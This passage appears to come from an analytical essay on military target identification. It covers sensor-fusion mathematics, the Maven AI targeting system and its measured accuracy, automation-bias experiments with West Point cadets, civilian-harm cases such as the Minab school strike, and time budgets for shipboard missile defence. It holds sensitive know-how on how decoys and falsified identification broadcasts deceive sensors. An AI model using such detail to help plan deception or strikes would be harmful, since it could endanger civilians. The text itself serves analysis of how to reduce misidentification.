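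The software next compares the sources in pairs to find contradictions. It flags a pair if one source makes an identity very likely and the other makes it very unlikely, or if the two strongly favour different identities. It can also flag a pair if the overall distance between their two lists is too large. The operator sees these warnings alongside the combined result, because multiplication alone can hide a disagreement behind one moderate figure.

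The software then multiplies the likelihoods together and applies the prior, which is the share of each kind of object that planners expect in the area. The standard calls this the "force mix ratio". A further test compares the sensor evidence with that expectation. If every sensor indicates an enemy bomber where planners expected none, the operator receives a warning because either the sensors or the planners are wrong.

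The last step turns the probabilities into a recommended identity label, such as "unknown", "neutral", "suspect" or "hostile". A loss table lists how much harm would follow from applying each label to each kind of object. The software multiplies these losses by the probabilities and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss. This is the same reasoning as for the firing threshold, applied to a label before anyone considers firing.

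A track can therefore become "hostile" without any new evidence about it. Suppose there are only two labels, and the loss table assigns a penalty of 100 to calling a neutral aircraft hostile and 25 to calling a hostile one neutral. The software will recommend "hostile" only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 100/125, or 80%. If the force raises its alert level and the second penalty becomes 200, the threshold drops to 33%, and a track at 50% changes from "neutral" to "hostile". Bodenmüller mentions switching loss tables in this way when peace gives way to tension, or when an object enters a self-defence zone. An officer who sees only the label cannot tell whether the evidence or the table has changed.

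For this reason, Bodenmüller prefers that units exchange likelihoods instead of labels. Military data links such as Link 16 can pass a label from one ship to another, but the receiving crew cannot tell what evidence it is based on. That is how the neighbouring unit in the worked example could count the same emission twice. The NATO standard has a chapter on dependencies between sources, so its drafters knew of the problem. Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* describes an early prototype, built to a draft of the standard, that recommends an identity for an aircraft and can explain the recommendation. With such an explanation, a crew could notice that two of the three reports came from one receiver.

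### The Dempster-Shafer alternative

Bayes' rule requires a probability for every possibility, even when the evidence says little about some of them. Dempster-Shafer theory allows a source to leave part of its support uncommitted. Suppose that a camera gives 0.6 of its support to "hostile" and leaves 0.4 undecided, while a flight-plan search gives 0.5 to "not hostile" and leaves 0.5 undecided. Multiplying each part of one by each part of the other gives:

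- hostile: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- not hostile: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- undecided: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- contradiction: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The standard rule discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 0.7. Support for "hostile" becomes about 0.43, and another 0.29 stays undecided. The method gives a range, from 0.43 if none of the undecided support belongs to "hostile" to 0.71 if all of it does. If the range is wide, the crew knows to look for more evidence, whereas a single Bayesian figure of 0.57 could come from either good evidence or almost none.

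Discarding the contradiction can also produce absurd results, as the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one sensor gives 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "airliner", and another gives 0.99 to "missile" and 0.01 to "airliner". "Airliner" is the only identity to which both sensors give any weight, so the rule assigns it complete certainty, even though each sensor gave it only 0.01. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the sensors' tables contain zeros in the same places. Both methods need a separate test for conflict and count a repeated report twice unless someone has recorded where it came from.

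### The steps AI shortens

The best-documented AI system for this work is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its main contractor is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map that shows users drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. Users can then compare available weapons and order a strike from the same screen.

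Software saves the most labour in image classification. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from its satellites. A model can search all the images for vehicles, and analysts can then check what it finds.

AI also speeds up matching and record searches. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Large language models let analysts ask questions about documents in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The same tools could flag contradictions that the NATO tests would miss, such as a recent photograph that does not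 match a ten-year-old description of a building.

AI can speed up the search of existing records, but it does not shorten the wait for new evidence. A radar must still complete another sweep, and a drone must still fly to where it can see the target. Suppose that staff need 50 minutes to find records and a drone then needs ten to get a fresh view. If software makes the search ten times faster, the total falls from 60 minutes to 15, a fourfold gain. A still faster search can save at most five more minutes. To save more than that, the force would have to skip the drone.

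Software also cannot settle a target's legal status or decide how much harm a mistake would do, and it does not remove approvals that commanders choose to require. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, said that planners fighting the Islamic State group in Syria in 2015 sometimes waited over 45 days for a target to be approved. He blamed restrictions on civilian harm, not a shortage of intelligence. A faster search would have done little to shorten that delay.

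### Measured gains and claimed gains

The figure supporters of Maven cite most comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to an assessment of the 2023–24 exercises that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps had been testing the system since late 2020, in at least ten rounds. A February 2023 exercise used simulated data.

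This is evidence of a large saving in labour, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war, two decades apart. Communications, sensors and weapons had all improved between the two, so Maven does not explain the whole difference. A controlled test would have given the same targets to two similar teams, only one of them using the software, and counted each team's errors. In 2026, CSIS still treated the exercise as the most striking public measure of what Maven adds to productivity. It reported that the system had improved dramatically since, but gave no newer test result.

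The figures from 2025 and 2026 have less behind them:

- CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. This is a count from a real operation, but it measures strikes, not correct identifications.
- An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold gain. Together these would account for the rise from 100 to 5,000 targets a day that the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports from an extract of Manson's book. Neither account describes how anyone measured the rise.
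- Hvylya also reports that a targeting cell can now go from detection to strike in minutes, where it once took hours.
- Palantir claims that Maven's number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. That shows demand, not accuracy.
- In June 2025 an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool that recommends actions to teams attacking fleeting targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the aim, which was to reduce the teams' mental workload and speed up parts of the process, but gives no results.

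The public accuracy figures are older and much less favourable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures measure object recognition, whereas the Scarlet Dragon comparison covers the work of a whole targeting cell. The models have probably improved since 2024, so 60% is a poor guide to their current accuracy, but it does show that a system's speed and accuracy need separate tests.

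Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that Maven's algorithms reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced them in December 2017. Civilian harm there increased. This is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because the military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. But the finding is a reason to doubt any general claim that the software made strikes safer for civilians.

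Shabibi also describes a case from Manson's book. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told NPR that the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died. The US military rejected the survivor's account. If the account is true, Maven detected and classified the vehicle correctly, but this did not establish that the vehicle was a lawful target.

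### Confidence scores that do not match error rates

Image-recognition models usually attach a score to each label, such as 0.95 for "launcher". A model is calibrated if its scores match how often its labels are right, so that about 95 of every 100 objects it labels "launcher" with a score of 0.95 are launchers. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that is right only 60% of the time is well calibrated if it always gives a score of 0.6, and a crew can use its output safely if they treat it as weak evidence.

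An overconfident model does more damage, because the combining software treats its score as accurate. Suppose engineers trained and tested a model on images, half of which showed hostile vehicles. A score of 0.95 then corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and the software gives the report a likelihood ratio of 19. If the model is right about only 70% of the images it scores at 0.95, the true ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3. Replacing the 20 in the worked example with 2.3, with the other two reports unchanged, lowers the final probability from 91% to about 54%.

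Even a well-calibrated score can mislead where the mix of objects differs from the training data. If half the vehicles in training were hostile, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. Where only one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, that ratio gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%. A crew who read "0.95" as the chance that the vehicle is hostile would overestimate it by a factor of about six. The software has to replace the training mix with the local one before it shows a probability.

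To make this correction, a force needs to know both how often the model misses targets and how often it raises false alarms, measured on the kinds of object and terrain the force will meet. An overall accuracy of 60% does not separate the two. In an area with 100 launchers and 10,000 lorries, a model that finds 60 of the launchers and mistakes 6% of the lorries for launchers produces 60 correct alerts and 600 false ones. If it mistakes only 0.1% of the lorries, it produces ten false alerts and is far more useful, though it still misses 40 launchers.

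### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

A model may fail when a scene differs from its training images. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. Snow, smoke, a new camera angle or a vehicle with improvised armour can have the same effect. The model's score may stay high even then, because it was never trained to recognise when an image is unlike those it was trained on. A force can partly guard against this by testing the model on local images before relying on it, and by giving its reports less weight in bad weather, as the NATO method does with reports from a jammed radar.

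Enemies also try to cause such errors. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times said that automatic targeting found "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. Camouflage mostly makes a system miss real targets, while decoys make it report false ones. A good decoy may fool several sensors at once. For example, an inflatable launcher with a metal coating and a heater can match a real launcher's shape on camera, its radar echo and its warmth on an infrared sensor. The three sensor reports are not independent, because a single deception explains them all.

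False data can also enter through an identification system. Civilian ships broadcast their name, type, position and a nine-digit number on the Automatic Identification System, which helps ships avoid collisions. Three of the digits give the country of registration. Bodenmüller says a warship without an intelligence database on board can use these digits to infer whose side a vessel is on. But a crew can easily falsify the broadcast, and an honest crew may have set up their equipment badly. The broadcast is therefore not reliable evidence of what a ship is unless a radar or camera confirms it.

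### Stale records at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that the United States had used outdated targeting data. The school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base.

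The school had been fenced off from the compound years before the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016. According to *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), staff reportedly built the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data and did not check them against current imagery.

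There were at least two warnings. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant systems were not connected. The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that a separate surveillance tool also detected the changes, but its findings never reached the target database. Better image recognition would not have helped with either failure, because the changes had already been detected.

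Accounts of AI's part in the Minab school strike conflict. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), which added that the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished in late October. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, lists excessive reliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts. These accounts are compatible if people left the record uncorrected and the software then recommended the site as a target. The evidence that the record was out of date is much stronger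 than the evidence that the software contributed.

Such a record is especially dangerous in a system that draws on many feeds. A database entry that labels a building as a barracks may reappear on a map, in a target list and in a language model's summary of the area. An analyst who consults all three will find that they agree, but only because they repeat the same observation, which may be ten years old. A new photograph would be more useful than any number of further searches through the same records. The worked example shows the harm of counting one report twice, and a widely copied error may be counted many more times. To prevent this, each item must include the date and source of the original observation, and the software must count all copies as one observation.

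### Warnings of civilians near a target

Some tools search the same data for reasons not to strike. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which its engineers demonstrated to Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2025, searches within a chosen distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian sites. It always checks the No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected places. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir suggests that users add mobile-phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid groups. A related program uses AI to search these less orderly sources, and its users confirm or reject what it finds.

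The demonstration did not measure how many civilian sites the tool finds or how often it gives false warnings. The tool's value also depends on the search radius and data sets the user chooses. A school 250 metres away will not appear in a search with a 200-metre radius, nor will a school that is missing from every chosen data set. An empty result therefore means only that the chosen data sets list no civilian site within the search radius.

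Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, start from the ways in which civilians have actually died, drawing on work that covered several thousand incidents. They propose four kinds of alert:

- people have entered the target area while the operators were concentrating on the target;
- the scene has changed since staff estimated the likely civilian harm, for instance because more vehicles are parked outside;
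- the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the operators were following;
- a red cross, red crescent or other protective symbol is visible.

The third alert addresses the matching error described earlier, in which a correct identity ends up on the wrong track. Australian forces had already tested the symbol alert in field experiments. The others were proposals, though Lewis and Ilachinski argue that the necessary techniques already existed. They add that a precision weapon does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target, because the attacker is aiming at them.

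Such warnings take time to act on, and a force may prefer to use the time it has saved for more strikes. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that speed is in tension with checking thoroughly for civilians. Spink cited a Washington Post investigation that found Israel had used AI in Gaza to generate new targets and keep up the pace of its strikes after exhausting its prewar list. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decisions and comply with the law. Deptula doubts that the civilian-warning tools would be useful in a war with China, with thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians.

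The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its procedures since the Minab strike and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. The software could catch a similar error by comparing the database entry with a recent image, which could reveal features such as the fence and second entrance at Minab, but the warning would also have to reach the people choosing the target. If the software searches only the old database, it will confirm the old label.

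## What human confirmation adds and where it fails

Human confirmation can prevent a false engagement only if the person confirming has evidence or knowledge the machine did not use, and enough time and independence to act on it.

### What the person should supply

Most directly, human confirmation adds an independent look at the evidence. An analyst who identifies a vehicle from recent drone video before reading the software's label gives the force a second identification, but adds much less if they read the label first and then look for the vehicle it describes.

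The person may also know things that no sensor has recorded, for instance that villagers cut grass on a certain ridge or that a friendly patrol has changed its route. Identification alone does not settle whether an engagement is lawful, so someone must judge that, and someone must answer for the decision.

Having someone answerable does not make the identification more accurate. In May 1999 a US Air Force bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and a review had missed the error. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy pilot, explains how little the pilot decides in such a mission. A team picks the target, a senior official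 approves it after consulting lawyers, and the pilot confirms that the release follows the rules of engagement. The crew could have made every check available in the cockpit and still hit the embassy.

### What the reviewer sees, and for how long

A reviewer using Maven may see an almost complete strike plan along with the target's label and picture. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike each target and generated options for the attack, including its direction and the munitions to use. The plan's completeness is no evidence that the identification is right, but it may make the target look more thoroughly checked than it is.

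Albergotti reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, but doesn't say how many of those minutes go to checking identity. The Decoder reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, which puts a rough limit on the time per target. One person working for 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten people splitting the list would have had about 14 minutes. The actual time depends on how many people reviewed the list and how much of it staff had checked before the war.

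Early accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that lists suspected combatants, said that officers had only seconds to approve a strike. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say those accounts are probably wrong, and they think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important human decision before any officer looked at a particular name.

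### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on the problem in a military population.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They could tell the two apart only by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were obscured. In most rounds the cadet answered, received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied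 whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

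Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap. Skill at the task may also matter, because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public got 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77%. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those invited, and took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar.

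The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. This is how a reviewer should behave, provided the description of the testing is true.

By the study's count, both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a far more common error than over-reliance. That figure is probably too high, because only about half the rounds carried correct advice, and people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations to reach it. The count seems to include people who were already right when the AI agreed with them and so had nothing to change.

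Real reviewers may defer more than these cadets did. The cadets gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who confirms or rejects an existing label may never form a separate opinion. The experiment also could not measure failures to act when the software gives no warning, such as overlooking a school it has not marked. Its subjects were students looking at still pictures, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for an answer.

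The comparison group came from a 2024 study of 9,000 adults by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who found that over-reliance was greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew more. In a 2016 review of experiments, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a force improves its software, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

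### How much a second look is worth

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and misidentifies 20 of them (2%). A reviewer who examines the evidence independently catches 80% of the errors, leaving four (0.4% of all targets). A reviewer who usually defers to the software catches 20%, leaving 16 (1.6%). A human reviews the targets in both cases, but the second reviewer's approvals lead to four times as many false engagements.

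| Arrangement | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors left per 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 (2.0%) |
| Independent reviewer | 20 | 16 | 4 (0.4%) |
| Deferential reviewer | 20 | 4 | 16 (1.6%) |
| Independent reviewer, but half the errors come from a record the reviewer also trusts | 20 | 8 | 12 (1.2%) |
| Better software, deferential reviewer | 10 | 2 | 8 (0.8%) |

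In the fourth row, the reviewer catches eight of the ten ordinary errors and none of the ten that come from the shared record. More effort would not help much, because even a reviewer who read the other evidence perfectly would miss those ten. In the last row, the force has halved the software's error rate but still makes twice as many mistakes as it would with the old software and an independent reviewer.

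A commander cannot easily use approval rates to tell the two kinds of reviewer apart. If neither rejects a correct target, the independent reviewer approves 984 of the 1,000 and the deferential one 996, and either figure could pass for careful work with good software. To measure the catch rate, a force would have to insert known errors into exercises and count how many its reviewers find.

An independent reviewer can also reject real targets. One who catches 16 errors but wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 real targets loses 49 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm from a false engagement compares with the harm from a missed target, as in the threshold calculation for firing.

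### Three mistakes that people confirmed

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown past to identify the helicopters by eye and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. According to Technology and Society, one crew member on an AWACS radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but another controller on board, who was in contact with the fighters, did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. The visual check was independent of the radar, but it was unreliable for pilots who were flying fast and knew of no friendly helicopters in the area.

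Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, had more sources and more time. In August 2009 the platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they engaged the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People*. However, the inputs may not have been independent. Soldiers who have heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see any movement as hostile, so the intercepts may have partly influenced what the snipers and gunners reported.

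In Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members at the airport, and commanders expected another attack. Operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb. He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the suspicious containers in his car probably held water. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war but blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He recommended new procedures in strike cells to counter that bias. The operators had many chances in those eight hours to notice their mistake, but they could also fit each new stop into the theory they already held.

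### How often misidentification killed civilians

Such errors have happened repeatedly. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, found that about half of all the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan were caused by misidentification, in which attackers aimed at civilians they believed were military targets. Friendly fire also caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17%) in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war.

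The Afghan figure is a share of casualties, so it does not show how often soldiers were wrong when they approved an attack. Measuring that would require a count of all the attacks they approved or declined. The figure also comes from a war against fighters without uniforms. But it does rule out the idea that most civilian deaths in such a war are unavoidable side effects of attacks on the right target.

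Individual cases show how reasonable a misidentification could seem. In Kunar province in May 2011, US soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The attack on them killed one girl and wounded four other young people. They had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

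Near Basra in March 2003, two American pilots noticed something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a panel marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who told them no friendly forces were near. They decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. The pilots had looked and asked the right question, but the controller's wrong answer led them to discount what they had seen.

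CNA also describes a strike in Uruzgan in February 2010 in which the operators were not short of time. A Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours, during which the vehicles changed direction several times and moved to about 12 kilometres from US forces. Imagery analysts at another site saw children in the video and told the crew. The analysts had no direct link to the ground team that would decide whether to attack, and the crew gave that team a more alarming description, so the analysts' correct observation did not reach it. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

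### Safeguards before the trigger decision

CNA concludes from such cases that requiring a person to approve each shot will not protect civilians adequately. In Afghanistan, the allied command had more success by moving work to earlier stages. From 2009, staff paid more attention to the risk to civilians when planning operations. They used surveillance to learn what normal activity looked like in an area before judging whether anything was suspicious. They also placed snipers in advance so that troops under fire would have less need for artillery or bombs. These measures left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure.

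Allied forces caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness and no rise in friendly casualties. The command changed its orders, training and tactics together, so nobody can say how much each measure contributed. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that extra care must lead to more soldiers' deaths.

One study of Afghanistan found that drones caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, even though they carried high-resolution cameras and a person approved the strikes. CNA attributes this to complicated chains of command and poor information sharing, and cautions that the finding is specific to that time and place. It proposes a "safety net" that combines better targeting practice, policy and testing, and would measure success by the number of mistaken engagements. Much of the human judgement would then go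 into deciding where a weapon may operate, establishing what else is in the area and choosing what evidence to collect.

Work done in advance can also introduce errors, as the Minab school strike illustrates. The New York Times reports that the outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data already labelled the building a military target when it reached Central Command. Officers are supposed to check older target data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a detailed image comparison, and that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

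The published inquiry into the strike is by a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. In September 2026 the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives the mission's combined toll for the two strikes as at least 178 civilians. *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that the mission called the attacks "indiscriminate".

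CNA notes that the law reserves the term "war crime" for intentional acts or serious negligence, not honest mistakes. The mission's finding therefore suggests more than an honest mistake, although "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court's. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry may establish who approved the school as a target and what they saw. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, a person was in the loop, but that person may have had no evidence with which to question the label.

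### The case for a person in ground combat

Ramos draws a different lesson from Khost. He accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision. In close ground combat, he argues, identification depends on reading intentions. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Soldiers interpret behaviour and social cues in context, whereas a computer compares pixels with statistical patterns and returns a probability. In Ramos's view, more data and computing power will not remove this difference, because war is chaotic and the enemy is trying to deceive.

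Experience in Afghanistan weakens the claim that people reliably provide this kind of understanding. During UN talks in 2017, one participant worried that an autonomous weapon could not recognise that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. CNA replies that American soldiers in Afghanistan had several times killed people who seemed threatening but turned out to be mentally ill or impaired. The Kunar soldiers also had to interpret behaviour in context, and the context of daily attacks pushed them towards the wrong conclusion.

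But human error does not show that a machine would do better. CNA's cases include no autonomous weapon facing the same choices, and some of them support Ramos. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. Nobody had told them to look for such clothes, though they recognised them too late for the first victims. A machine without a rule for such clothing, or training on similar scenes, might have kept firing.

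Technology and Society proposes to settle the matter with tests, which would have to show that an autonomous weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. The essay judged in 2019 that computer vision was far from meeting that standard, but the technology it assessed is now seven years old. CNA likewise wants states to compare the rates of mistaken engagements with and without autonomy. It argues that if autonomous weapons made fewer such mistakes, using them might even count as a feasible precaution under Article 57.

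Such a comparison could test much of Ramos's argument about accuracy, provided the trials included deception, civilians and situations the designers had not foreseen. It would not address responsibility. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and reducing the error rate would not give the force a person who could say the same. A force could partly address this by holding commanders answerable for where and when they activate a weapon, but that responsibility is more distant than responsibility for authorising a particular shot.

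Ramos confines the objection to ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over the open ocean and in structured airspace. CNA also treats air defence as easier, because civilians are seldom present or are easier to identify, and because missiles and combat aircraft are more distinctive than a person in a street. It adds that friendly aircraft remain at risk.

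## Why point defence may leave no time for confirmation

A missile over open sea may be easier to identify than a person in a street, but it can leave a crew far less time to confirm the target. The crew has roughly the time between when the defenders can first detect the missile and when it would hit, minus the time the sensors, computers and interceptors need.

### A ship's time budget

The curve of the earth hides a missile that flies just above the waves until it is close. A ship's radar can first see it at a distance, in kilometres, of roughly:

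d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ is the height of the radar antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The factor 4.12 comes from the earth's radius, adjusted because air bends radar beams slightly downwards. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, d is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

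Suppose the crew want to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, so that the wreckage does not reach the ship. Their interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and tracking, identification and launch take 5 seconds each.

| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection until the missile is 5 km away | 75 s | 25 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 s | −5 s |
| Tracking | −5 s | −5 s |
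| Identification checks | −5 s | −5 s |
| Launch | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for a person | 55 s | 5 s |

With these illustrative delays, tripling the missile's speed cuts the time left for the officer from 55 seconds to 5, because every other step takes as long as before. The officer could study the track and question a colleague in 55 seconds, but can do little more than read the label in 5.

Allowing time for a second shot, in case the first misses, leaves a person even less time to decide. If the crew need 5 seconds to see that the first shot has missed and another 10 to launch again and reach the target, a person has about 36 seconds to decide against the slower missile. Against the faster one, there is no time for a second shot even without a human decision.

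Raising the ship's antenna from 20 to 40 metres extends its horizon only from 28 to 35 kilometres. A radar aircraft at 8,000 metres could detect the same missile from almost 380 kilometres away, provided its radar can pick out the missile against the sea. At 300 metres per second, the missile would take 21 minutes to cover that distance. The time available for confirmation therefore depends partly on which sensors accompany the ship.

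The few published timings are broadly consistent with this estimate. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, an undated training text on US naval equipment, gives less than a minute from the first detection of a cruise missile to its engagement. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes simulated shots at the US Navy's school for Aegis crews. Sailors doing every step by hand launched in well under a minute. Computer help with the firing solution more than halved that time, and the fully automatic mode launched within a few seconds. The estimate above allows about 70 seconds for everything up to launch against the slower missile and 20 against the faster one. Manual control would meet the 70-second limit but might miss the 20-second one. A crew under real attack might also be slower than one that expects a single simulated target.

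Radar can detect a ballistic missile much earlier than a low-flying one, but the missile's whole flight may be short. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then the US naval commander in the Middle East, told CBS in 2024 that about 75 seconds passed between a launch and impact, and that a destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 seconds of that to decide whether to fire, according to remarks quoted by The Palestine Chronicle. Cooper was discussing the anti-ship ballistic missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement fired at ships in the Red Sea, so these times do not apply to every threat there. Task & Purpose describes twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles that the Houthis launched over ten hours during the deployment of the destroyer USS Carney, an average of one every 43 minutes.

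### Several missiles at once

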